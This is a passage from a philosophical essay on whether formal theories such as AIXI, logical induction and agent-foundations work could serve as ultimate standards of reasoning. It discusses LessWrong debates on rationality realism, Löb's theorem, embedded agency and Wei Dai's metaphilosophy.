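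This objection assumes that a machine could handle exceptions only by listing them. An ordinary spam filter learns from thousands of messages that people have marked as junk, then adds up the weights of the words in each new message. Its arithmetic is strict, but the filter contains no exceptionless rule about which messages are junk. It can treat "free" as a sign of junk in one message and let it pass in another because of the surrounding words. Turing's machine already allowed for this by combining fixed rules of operation with changeable rules learned from experience.

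In a later introduction to the chapter, Govier says her claim that strict rules for interpreting discourse cannot be found was "over-confident". She also suspects it was naïve to presume that artificial intelligence would need such rules. When she wrote the chapter, machine translation had stalled outside narrow subjects, and she blamed the apparently infinite background knowledge it required. She notes that, decades later, even former sceptics sometimes use Google Translate. She allows that programmers might be able to code the cues that human readers rely on, but she is still inclined to doubt it and says she understands the possibilities imperfectly.

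Her doubt looks weaker now than when she expressed it, because language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, can often pick out the premises and conclusion of a passage like Locke's. But their designers did this without writing down the rules of interpretation that she thought nobody could write. She still holds that interpreting an argument takes a great deal of background knowledge and a sense of context, and the success of these programs is no reason to disagree.

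### Putting a claim into a proof language

Even in mathematics, some preparatory work remains. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks each step. If the program accepts the proof, there is almost no doubt that the formal statement follows from the axioms. But someone still has to establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

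Suppose a person or a program tries to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes:

*For every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.*

This is trivially true, though it looks right. If we let p be 4, which isn't prime, the "if" clause is false, and in classical logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. A checker would accept a proof a few lines long, but we would learn nothing from it about Goldbach's conjecture. The correct version requires p and q both to be prime *and* to add up to n.

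The checker has made no error, since both versions are well-formed statements of the language. To notice the mistake, someone has to compare the formal sentence with the claim in ordinary words. That person could use a second program to translate the sentence back into English, or test whether the sentence has consequences that the conjecture lacks, but would still have to judge whether the translation matched the original claim or the consequences were wrong.

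Williamson describes a similar comparison in the logic of possibility. A logician may conjecture that the formulas true of what people *can* do are exactly those that hold in some class of mathematical models. She tests this against things people already know, for example that some runners can finish a mile in under four minutes, or that someone who can run and cannot fly can run without flying. But she doesn't have to defer to every informal judgement. If the models show that some of her judgements conflict, she may give one up and keep the models.

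## Whether there is a simple theory of ideal reasoning

Perhaps people have to rely on informal judgement only because nobody has yet found the right theory of reasoning. Many members of the forum LessWrong have hoped to find general laws of good reasoning. Some wanted to live by these laws. Others, including researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted to use them to understand and build reasoning machines.

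People in the field call this second project agent foundations. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies agents, which exist in the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. Altair thinks these methods suit the subject because what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of. He compares agent foundations to the theory of computation, which Turing worked out in 1936 without doing experiments.

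An anonymous commenter replied that computation may be a rare piece of luck, because people remember the everyday concepts that turned out to have a neat mathematical theory and forget the many that did not. Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, but after more than three years of work he did not yet have a theory to test. So it is still an open question whether reasoning has a neat mathematical theory.

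### Momentum and fitness

In a September 2018 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo used momentum and evolutionary fitness to illustrate the question of whether ideal reasoning has a simple theory. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a 2 kg ball moving at 3 metres a second has a momentum of 6 kg m/s whatever it is made of, and physicists can prove general results about how momentum behaves. Evolutionary fitness, roughly how well equipped an organism is to leave descendants, is just as important in biology, but biologists have no simple equation for it in terms of the organism's basic traits. The effect of a trait can depend on the environment, as with thick fur, which helps in the Arctic but harms in a desert. Ngo thought that calculating an organism's fitness would basically require describing the whole organism and its environment.

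Ngo used "rationality realism" for the outlook on which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. He listed ideas that seem natural to people who share it, including these:

- a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general;
- there is an ideal decision theory;
- given certain evidence, there is an objectively correct credence to have in a claim, even for someone with limited computing power;
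- some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics;
- contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad even when they have no clear bad consequences.

He did not claim that all of these were false, but he doubted the outlook behind them, mainly because human brains, human concepts and artificial neural networks are all messy. He admitted that people cope well in areas that evolution never prepared them for, such as physics, and that this counts in favour of realism. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and this doesn't make fitness easier to formalise.

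The last idea on the list came up when Ngo told a friend that it was fine for his moral preferences to contain some contradictions. The friend said this was like accepting the intuition that 51 is prime as an axiom (51 is 3 × 17). Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food. The friend then predicted that a much more intelligent version of Ngo would find that the contradiction broke his thinking. Ngo replied that there may be no single correct way to make him more intelligent, so there may be no fact about what the improved Ngo would think.

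### Replies to Ngo

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thought Ngo was wrong even about fitness. Biologists can define it by the expected number of descendants, and they routinely study evolution with mathematical models. A particular organism is complicated, but the theory covers organisms in general. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets could predict which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. A human brain is one arbitrary example of an intelligent system, so its messiness is no reason to doubt that intelligence in general has a simple theory.

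Kosoy also argued that there has to be a simple theory of rationality. The argument was that we expect fundamental physics to be simple, and rationality is in a sense more fundamental, because people use it to find the correct physics. Ngo found this somewhat compelling but could imagine a world where it was false. The inference does look weak, because a tool for discovering simple laws, such as a telescope, need not be simple itself.

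Another commenter pointed out that algorithms often get more complicated as they get better. The obvious way to multiply two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ steps, and mathematicians have found methods that take about $n^{2.8}$ and $n^{2.4}$. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the three methods take a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps, but the fastest is by far the hardest to describe. Ways of thinking may also get more complicated as they get better. Kosoy replied that either some nearly optimal method is simple enough for people to find, or the methods get more complicated without limit as they get faster, and mathematicians could hope to prove whichever is true. A theory about algorithms can be simple even if the best algorithms are complicated.

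Her model for such a theory is learning theory, which proves how well a learner will do on new cases. Suppose a program has a list of 1,000 possible rules for recognising junk email, one of which is always right, and it discards any rule that makes a mistake. A rule that is wrong about at least 10% of messages has at most a $0.9^{100}$ chance of getting through 100 random messages without an error. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most

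$$1000 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 0.027.$$

This holds whatever the rules are about and however messy the program is. But someone has to supply the list of rules, and new messages have to come from the same source as the old ones. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out Kosoy's plan for extending such results to agents. She posted a paper on sequence prediction on LessWrong in April 2026.

Abram Demski, who then worked on agent foundations, objected to the word "realism". He thought rationality was probably more like fitness than like momentum, but that this made little difference to whether people should study it. Biologists cannot calculate the fitness of a given fox, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. He thought people who study agents should want to find an equivalent theory.

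Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a rough theory can be enlightening but doubted that engineers could build much on it. People make complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough for those working above it to ignore its details. A programmer who writes "x + y" doesn't have to think about how the chip adds. Shah thought that only very precise theories can support such layers. Demski answered that people can also become confident that a system is safe by finding an argument with few assumptions, each very likely. Computer security experts work this way, without an exact model of the attacker.

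*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, notes that the participants disagree even about what they are disagreeing about. It suggests that Ngo doubted whether there is a neat theory to discover, while Shah doubted whether having one would make AI systems safer. Only Ngo's doubt bears on whether a formal theory could be an ultimate standard, since a theory can be correct without making AI systems safer.

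Ngo later changed his mind. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he said that we can hope for a more precise theory of intelligence, and he compared intelligence to the concept of energy. In a 2025 comment on Altair's post, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to say how close. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He doesn't argue for his new view in the comment, so it is a reason to reexamine his earlier doubts but doesn't answer them.

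### AIXI

The most complete candidate for a theory of ideal reasoning is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is simple to state, and it combines all the parts that earlier theories left separate, including initial credences. Ngo nevertheless regarded it as brute force, so he did not count it as the simple and powerful theory that realists expect.

AIXI acts in rounds. In each round it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. A program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is Occam's razor as a formula, an idea that Ray Solomonoff had introduced for prediction in 1964. After some rounds, AIXI keeps only the programs that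 reproduce everything it has observed, given what it did. The total weight it gives to a history is

$$\xi(\text{observations and rewards} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{p \text{ reproduces them}} 2^{-|p|}.$$

It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. This is conditionalization and expected utility maximization, with the initial credences specified.

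No computer can carry this out. To find the sum, it would have to determine which programs reproduce the history, but some programs run for a very long time before producing any output, and others run forever without producing any. Turing's work implies that no algorithm can always tell these apart. A computer could run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that succeed, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing, or whether the missing weight would change which action is best.

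One can still treat AIXI as a criterion rather than a procedure, as Carr does with ideal norms. The more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose AIXI faces two buttons, cares only about its next reward, and has a history that only two programs fit, one in which the left button gives the reward and one in which the right button does.

| | in one language | in another |
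|---|---|---|
| length of "left pays" | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| length of "right pays" | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| credence that left pays | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| button AIXI presses | left | right |

The choice of language matters little for prediction. Adding a translator to the front of a program lets it run in another language, so switching languages lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. Hutter proved that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. A different language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

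### A bad choice of language

Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such protection against a bad prior when it acts. A predictor observes the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent never presses the button that gives a reward, it may never learn that the button does so.

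Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button. Then imagine a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. They construct a language in which the initial weight of this world is 0.5, while the usual mixture of all programs gets a weight of only 0.005. (The second number can be as small as one likes.)

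While the agent keeps to the policy, the two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. The evidence therefore never changes their ratio of 100 to 1, and the agent continues to believe with a probability of about 0.99 that deviating leads to hell. Even if deviating would otherwise bring the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is at most

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

The agent obeys the policy as long as the usual mixture leads it to expect more than 0.01 from obeying. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts one digit in three correctly. The agent then averages 1/3 forever, although it could average 1/2 by guessing at random. If it cared only about the next reward, the threat of hell would not make it obey, and it would predict well.

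Another bad language affects an AIXI that counts rewards only from a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there is one round and two buttons. Every program in this language begins with an extra bit, and if that bit is 1, the program swaps the two buttons. For every program that gives a reward for pressing the left button, an equally long one therefore gives the same reward for pressing the right. AIXI expects the same reward from both buttons and has no reason to prefer one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

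AIXI is still optimal in a formal sense with all these priors. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. Any two different policies act differently at some point, and there is a computable world that rewards the first forever from that point and punishes the second. The second policy therefore can't do at least as well as the first in every computable world.

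In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by average reward across all worlds, weighted by program length. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on this measure, but the score again depends on the language used for the programs. An AIXI that uses one language can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a language that gives it a score close to the maximum.

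The obvious defence is that these languages are contrived and AIXI should use a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural languages by how easily each can imitate the others, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require short translators to and from some ordinary language, but someone has to choose that language, and the requirement may not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's formula, programs written in the ordinary language need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic language of the example. The translator in the other direction is longer, but not by much if the dogma is simple.

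Leike and Hutter also discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores more. Whatever its language, its average performance approaches the best available in the situations it gets into. But it has to try things that it believes are very likely to be disastrous, and it may end up in a trap where even the best available performance is terrible. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. It specifies the initial credences that subjective Bayesians leave open, but only once a language has been chosen.

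### Elegance, description and use

Even if someone found a natural language for AIXI, we would still have to ask what the theory was for. In his essay series *Meta-theory of rationality*, Cole Wyeth asks when a theory of rationality is useful for building agents, for describing them or for becoming a better one. He thinks AIXI is arguably the closest thing we have to an algorithm for intelligence that fits on half a page of a textbook. But the theory of Markov decision processes, though less elegant, has probably been far more useful to engineers. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. Many video games meet this condition exactly, and the assumption makes practical algorithms possible.

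A theory of intelligence might also be elegant without describing human brains or any other actual agent. Wyeth has some evidence that AIXI's method of prediction describes language models, though he calls the connection very loose. In the discussion of Altair's post, he says he predicted that language models would, without further training, be reasonably good at predicting sequences produced by random programs, and that apparently they are.

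AIXI describes an agent in the world less well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its environment, must be larger than the environment, and affects it only through fixed channels. A person is a small part of the world she reasons about, and she may need to predict her own brain.

Wyeth also asks whether a theory's arbitrary details matter. Changing the number of symbols on a Turing machine's tape doesn't affect what such machines can compute, but changing AIXI's language can greatly affect what it does. He suspects that giving AIXI long records of past interactions would solve the problem. A record in which someone pressed the right button and came to no harm would refute the simplest dogma, but not one on which the punishments begin the day after the record ends. To dismiss that hypothesis, AIXI needs a language in which it has a long description,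 just as Yudkowsky needed a reason to dismiss the idea that Occam's razor would stop working on a particular date.

### Choosing between formal systems

David Chapman, who writes the website Meaningness, thinks a theory of ideal reasoning is the wrong kind of thing to look for. He uses "rationality" for systematic, formal methods, and "meta-rationality" for skill in choosing, combining and changing such methods. The cook who realises that her decision table should include eggshell is using this skill, and so is a statistician who notices that her data don't suit her usual test.

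According to Chapman, an account of this skill is what he calls an understanding, rather than a theory. An understanding is a collection of useful distinctions that people need before they can state any theory, which consists of claims that are true or false. He holds that decision theory is "not even false", because it is about utility, which almost certainly does not exist. Treating something in the world *as if* it were utility can still be useful, but someone has to judge when.

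Chapman says he has several times met the rationalist objection that there can't be any good thinking beyond rationality, because any computation follows formal rules and human brains obey the laws of physics. He replies that a process can be formal without being rational, like the program described earlier that bets by the gamblers' rule.

A better reply is that meta-rationality is just more rationality. If choosing well between formal systems means choosing ones that work, people who do it well are presumably responding to evidence about what works, and a general enough theory of learning would cover that too. Some LessWrong writers with views related to Chapman's say that people ultimately choose their standards of truth because those standards are useful. A rationalist critic replied that nobody can find out what is useful without knowing something about the world.

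Chapman allows that if "rationality" means any thinking that works well, it includes meta-rationality, but he finds that definition too vague to build a theory on. He also allows that someone might extend existing theories to cover meta-rationality. He knows of few if any detailed studies of it, and says his own account rests largely on anecdotes and personal experience. His argument does not show that a formal theory of meta-rationality is impossible. But a rationalist who says such a theory must exist has not thereby supplied one. AIXI is not such a theory, because it cannot choose its own language.

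### A theory of intelligence and a standard for reasoning

Ngo's list combined two kinds of claim, either of which could be true without the other. It included the claim that a simple theory describes intelligence, which is about how certain systems work, and the claims that there is a correct credence to have and an ideal decision theory, which are about what people ought to think and do.

If biologists did find a simple equation for fitness, they could predict who will have the most descendants, but it would not follow that anybody ought to have more. Similarly, an exact theory of intelligence could predict which systems will reach their goals in which environments, but it would not settle whether those goals are worth having. AIXI does not choose its goals, since its rewards come from outside.

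The standard for good reasoning could also be simple even if intelligence is not. The product of two matrices has a one-line definition, although the fastest known methods for computing it are very complicated. Good reasoning might likewise have a short criterion, such as believing what the evidence supports, even if every system that nearly meets it is as messy as a brain. So Ngo's point about messiness is evidence against a simple procedure for reasoning, but not against a simple criterion.

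A realist can try to connect the two claims by pointing out that everyone has goals. If a theory established which ways of thinking achieve goals most reliably, people would have a reason to think in those ways. This works as advice, but "most reliably" has no meaning until someone specifies which possible worlds count and how much each one counts. DiGiovanni and Clifton found the same difficulty with winning. In AIXI, the programming language sets these weights, and almost any action can be made the best one by choosing a suitable language. Even if Müller's search had succeeded and one language had turned out to be mathematically special, a person could still ask why the world should be likely to have a short description in that language.

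## Attempts to formalise reasoning about reasoning

AIXI cannot choose its own programming language. One response is to look for a larger theory that covers the choice of theories, including itself. That theory would include the judgement people use to assess it. Logicians have known since the 1930s that this plan has a limit, at least if the theory is meant to assess itself by proof.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

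Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns "this is a proof of that sentence" into a claim about numbers. A formal theory of arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs. One such claim is that the theory is consistent, meaning it has no proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

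Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Let $T$ be such a theory, and let $\Box S$ abbreviate "$T$ proves $S$". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S.$$

The sentence $\Box S \rightarrow S$ means that if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this sentence only when it can also prove $S$ itself, even though the implication looks harmless for every $S$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows if we let $S$ be 0 = 1. "If $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is then equivalent to "$T$ does not prove 0 = 1", which means that $T$ is consistent. So if $T$ proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

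Löb's proof uses Gödel's coding to construct a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $S$". Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$.

1. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, because checking a proof is a simple calculation.
2. From $L$ and the fact that $T$ proves $L$, one can infer $S$. So if $T$ proves $L$, it proves $S$.
3. $T$ contains enough arithmetic to carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $S$".
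4. By assumption, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$". Putting the two together, it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $S$".
5. But that sentence is $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, and it also proves that it proves $L$.
6. From steps 4 and 5, $T$ proves $S$.

An agent that believes whatever its theory proves might try to trust its own proofs without restriction by adding the principle that everything it can prove, including with the help of this principle, is true. Its theory would then contain $\Box S \rightarrow S$ for every sentence $S$, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, including that 0 = 1, that an act is safe, and that the same act is not safe.

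The agent could more cautiously add only the principle that whatever its *old* theory proves is true. This is safe if the old theory was sound, but the new theory is stronger, and the agent has no such principle for it. It can keep adding principles without ever reaching a theory that includes one about itself.

Löb's theorem matters if an agent must hand its work to a successor. Suppose the successor will act only on proofs that its acts are safe. The first agent can't inspect all those proofs in advance, so it wants to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem prevents this. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor can then approve only one whose theory is weaker still. Researchers in agent foundations call this the Löbian obstacle.

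The theorems still allow an agent to act on many of its proofs. If it has proved that a bridge will hold, it can believe this without any general principle about its proofs. It can also prove each claim of the form "if $T$ proves $S$ in at most a million symbols, then $S$". There are only finitely many strings of that length or less. If one of them is a proof of $S$, then $T$ proves $S$, and if none is, the agent can prove this in $T$ by checking them all. The agent cannot prove the generalisation to proofs of every length.

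People can also have good reasons to think that a theory is consistent even if it cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Similarly, people who expect the opposite of whatever has usually happened can use that method to endorse it. Gödel's theorems also do not show that informal judgement does better than formal theories. Frege judged the axioms on which he based arithmetic to be laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

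The theorems rule out a formal theory that certifies all its own proofs. They leave open whether a theory could be the correct criterion of good reasoning without doing this. They also concern proof rather than confidence, so an agent might be able to trust itself if it settled for less than certainty.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives credences to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They describe it as a market. Every day, a machine adds theorems of a formal theory to a growing list, and the market sets prices for tickets that each pay one dollar if a particular sentence is true. These prices, which range from zero to one dollar, are the reasoner's credences.

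Traders are computer programs that buy and sell tickets based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Its tickets on unsettled sentences are valued under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its total worth never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments but has no upper limit over time. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion for good credences is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

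Suppose the sentence for day $n$ is that a certain digit of π, too far along to compute in the time available, is a 7. Suppose also that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient program can find a pattern in them. If the market kept pricing the sentences at 20 cents, a trader could sell a ticket on each, collecting 20 cents every time and paying out a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. By keeping its debts small compared with its winnings, the trader could limit its losses while its profits grew forever. A market that meets the criterion must therefore bring its prices towards 10 cents. A sensible person would bet on the digits in the same way, although each sentence is either provable or refutable and the probability axioms would require a credence of 0 or 1.

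To show that some market meets the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list all efficient traders, limit their budgets, and combine them into a single trader in which those further down the list count for less. The combined trader's orders vary smoothly with the prices. A theorem about fixed points then guarantees that on each day there are prices at which its orders gain almost nothing, however the sentences turn out. If the market limits the gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars, the combined trader can never make more than

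$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1 \text{ dollar}.$$

If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

The logical induction criterion is a weakened version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books. If arithmetic implies Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematician with a credence of 0.95 in it violates the probability axioms, but nobody without a proof can be sure of profiting from bets with her. Under the criterion, incoherence counts against a reasoner only if an efficient trader could keep making money from it. The reasoner's credences, treated as prices, become fully coherent only in the limit.

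It also lets a reasoner have sensible credences about itself, such as its credence in the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is clearly below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders will buy. If the price is clearly above, the sentence is false and they will sell. Over a series of such sentences, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from knowing which side of it the price is on.

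The market can assign a high price to a limited form of its theory's consistency. If $T$ is consistent, the price on day $n$ of "$T$ has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than $2^n$ symbols" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, though nobody could check all those proofs by day $n$. The price of the unrestricted claim that $T$ is consistent never gets arbitrarily close to a dollar, because $T$ does not prove it.

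The result most relevant to the Löbian obstacle is about trusting one's future self. Roughly, the market's price for a sentence today, conditional on its price being above 90 cents on some later day, is at least about 90 cents. The reasoner thus defers to a later self that has had more time to calculate. Löb's argument doesn't carry over to this kind of trust. Step 2 combined two things that $T$ proves, which involves no loss of certainty, whereas doubts about two claims can add up, as in the preface paradox.

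Logical induction is a real success in formalising reasoning about reasoning, although the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Traders represent ways of predicting theorems, and those that predict well become rich and influence the prices more. The method therefore learns how to reason about mathematics without being told which ways work. But $T$ determines which tickets pay, and no trader can make money by betting that an axiom of $T$ is false. The order of the list affects the early prices, as the choice of language does in AIXI, and the guarantees are about the long run. The reasoner also cannot conclude that being exploitable is the wrong thing to worry about.

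### An agent inside its world

Predicting theorems doesn't affect which theorems are true, but an agent's predictions about itself can affect what it does. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about her own future choices. Demski and Garrabrant say they understand how someone like Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well.

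Even a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill causes trouble for an agent like her. Suppose a program knows its own code and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each act. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The program can reason as follows:

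1. Suppose $S$ is provable. Then, if I search long enough, I will find the proof and take the $5.
2. In that case I get $5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. I don't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false "if" clause is true.
4. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true.

$S$ is therefore provable by Löb's theorem. The program finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and more computing time would not help.

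The problem seems to be that "if I took the $10, I would get $0" counts as true merely because the agent won't take the $10. But nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would follow from an act that the agent can prove it won't perform. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't provide one, because an agent certain that it will take the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of 0, and would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected utility of taking the $10.

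Adding some uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't ensure a sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that almost always takes the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged robot would do many other harmful things. So it expects going right to end badly and keeps going left. A robot that sometimes tried each path at random could learn better, but only if it got many chances.

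They group the open problems under four headings:

- Decision theory has to explain what an agent like Emmy should expect from acts she won't perform, and how she should treat copies of herself.
- World-models have to fit inside an agent that is smaller than the world. The true description of the world is then not among her hypotheses, and many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that it is.
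- Delegation requires an agent to trust a more intelligent successor, despite the Löbian obstacle, and requires the successor to respect goals that its maker may have stated badly.
- An agent also has to keep its own parts from working against it, as when a part that she set up to make money pursues money at the expense of everything else.

The problem of assessing a theory is most acute for world-models. An agent may discover that its goals are stated in concepts that match nothing in the world. Someone who had devoted her life to saving souls and then came to believe that there are none would be in this position. She can't use her old theory to work out what to want instead, because it has no terms for the alternatives. *Embedded Agency* presents these problems as unsolved, and they may turn out to have formal solutions. But Demski and Garrabrant recognise that the program in the five-and-ten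 problem chooses badly before they have a theory that explains why.

### Demski's hierarchy of doubts

In 2020, Demski proposed looking for a theory in which an agent could revise its standards at every level. He started from the idea that what a person should do depends on her goals and beliefs. She may be uncertain about her goals, so it also depends on her beliefs about them. She may also be uncertain about decision theory, so she needs a way of deciding that accounts for this uncertainty. People can reasonably doubt how to use anything else that is added to this list.

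This happens quickly in the case of the walker with the umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4, and she has a credence of 0.7 that she should maximise expected utility and 0.3 that she should choose the act with the best worst outcome. She might average the two theories' scores.

| | take the umbrella | leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| expected utility (credence 0.7) | 5 | 6 |
| worst outcome (credence 0.3) | 5 | 0 |
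| weighted average | 5 | 4.2 |

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella may be unsure which of two theories of rational choice to follow. She should take the umbrella if she averages the two theories' scores for each option, but leave it at home if she follows the theory she finds more credible. She may also doubt that the scores are comparable enough to average, and any rule for handling that doubt would be open to doubt as well.

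Demski accepted that this regress goes on forever. He wanted a system that learns about all the levels at once, including lessons that apply across levels, instead of one that stops at a fixed set of goals or a fixed decision theory. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that people can keep examining the assumptions they reason with. He described his regress as one of uncertainty, not of justification. He claimed that people are uncertain at every level and have to manage this somehow, not that a belief needs infinitely many supports. He also distinguished the question of what someone ought to believe from the question of how her brain works. An explanation of her brain has to stop somewhere, because her beliefs and values are in her neurons.

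He still wanted the result to be a strong formal theory, with weaker assumptions than usual. A reader objected that these aims conflict, because a formal system has assumptions that can't be revised within it. If absolutely everything can be revised, then only the laws of physics limit what conclusions could be reached, and it is hard to see how the result could be a theory of rationality.

Demski replied that a programmable computer has a rigid structure, unlike an arbitrary lump of matter, but can run almost any program. Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI uses, is less flexible. It can learn a huge range of patterns, but it can never learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to compare hypotheses. Demski was aiming for something between the two, with a fixed underlying system that could learn any particular way of selecting hypotheses.

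According to this reply, something does stay fixed, but it need not be a standard of reasoning. Like Turing's rules of operation, the fixed part would determine how the system changes without being a principle the system accepts. The reader granted that his own neurons go on learning in their usual way whether or not he thinks that way is valid. He added that an agent may have reason to doubt or replace its hardware.

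However, a learning system is less neutral than a computer, because a computer does nothing until someone programs it, while a learning system has to respond to corrections in some particular way. Two such systems could receive the same corrections and end up treating different ones as reliable. Someone choosing between the systems would need a reason to prefer one, and could not defer to both. So even if Demski's theory worked, people would still have to judge its fixed part from outside, though there might be much less to judge.

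The same reader worried about what beliefs would mean in such a system. Many young children think that the words of their language are the *real* names of things. Most people understand what the children mean, but it is hard to say what would make the belief true. Demski suggested that the belief gets its meaning from the inferences people draw with it, such as that foreigners use the wrong words, and from long reflection on how to understand it. The reader answered that a confused belief has no consistent use to describe. Logical induction avoids this problem because $T$ determines which tickets pay out. A system that can revise both its beliefs and how it uses them has nothing like $T$ to determine whether those beliefs are true.

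### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Philosophers already revise their standards at many levels, though nobody can say exactly how. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks people should try to find out. He calls this solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how he reached this view. Bayesian probability seemed to him an elegant solution to problems in the philosophy of science, so he asked where probability theory came from. One answer was decision theory, which seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy.

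In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai argues that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. It may be able to solve problems of any kind, but it is extremely slow, so people have got more out of it by using it to find methods. They worked out how to do science instead of settling scientific questions one at a time by philosophical argument, and they did something similar with logic and decision theory. Dai suggests doing the same for philosophy itself. He also thinks that a powerful AI system, or a civilisation, that followed mistaken philosophical ideas could waste most of what the future might contain.

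He compares philosophy to a machine that can change its answer. Suppose a computer prints "true" for Goldbach's conjecture, then tests the even numbers in turn and changes its answer to "false" if one fails. It will end up with the correct answer after at most one change, but as long as the screen shows "true", nobody can tell whether that answer is final. Philosophers likewise keep meeting new arguments and never know whether they have heard the last important one, whereas in mathematics a proof usually ends the debate.

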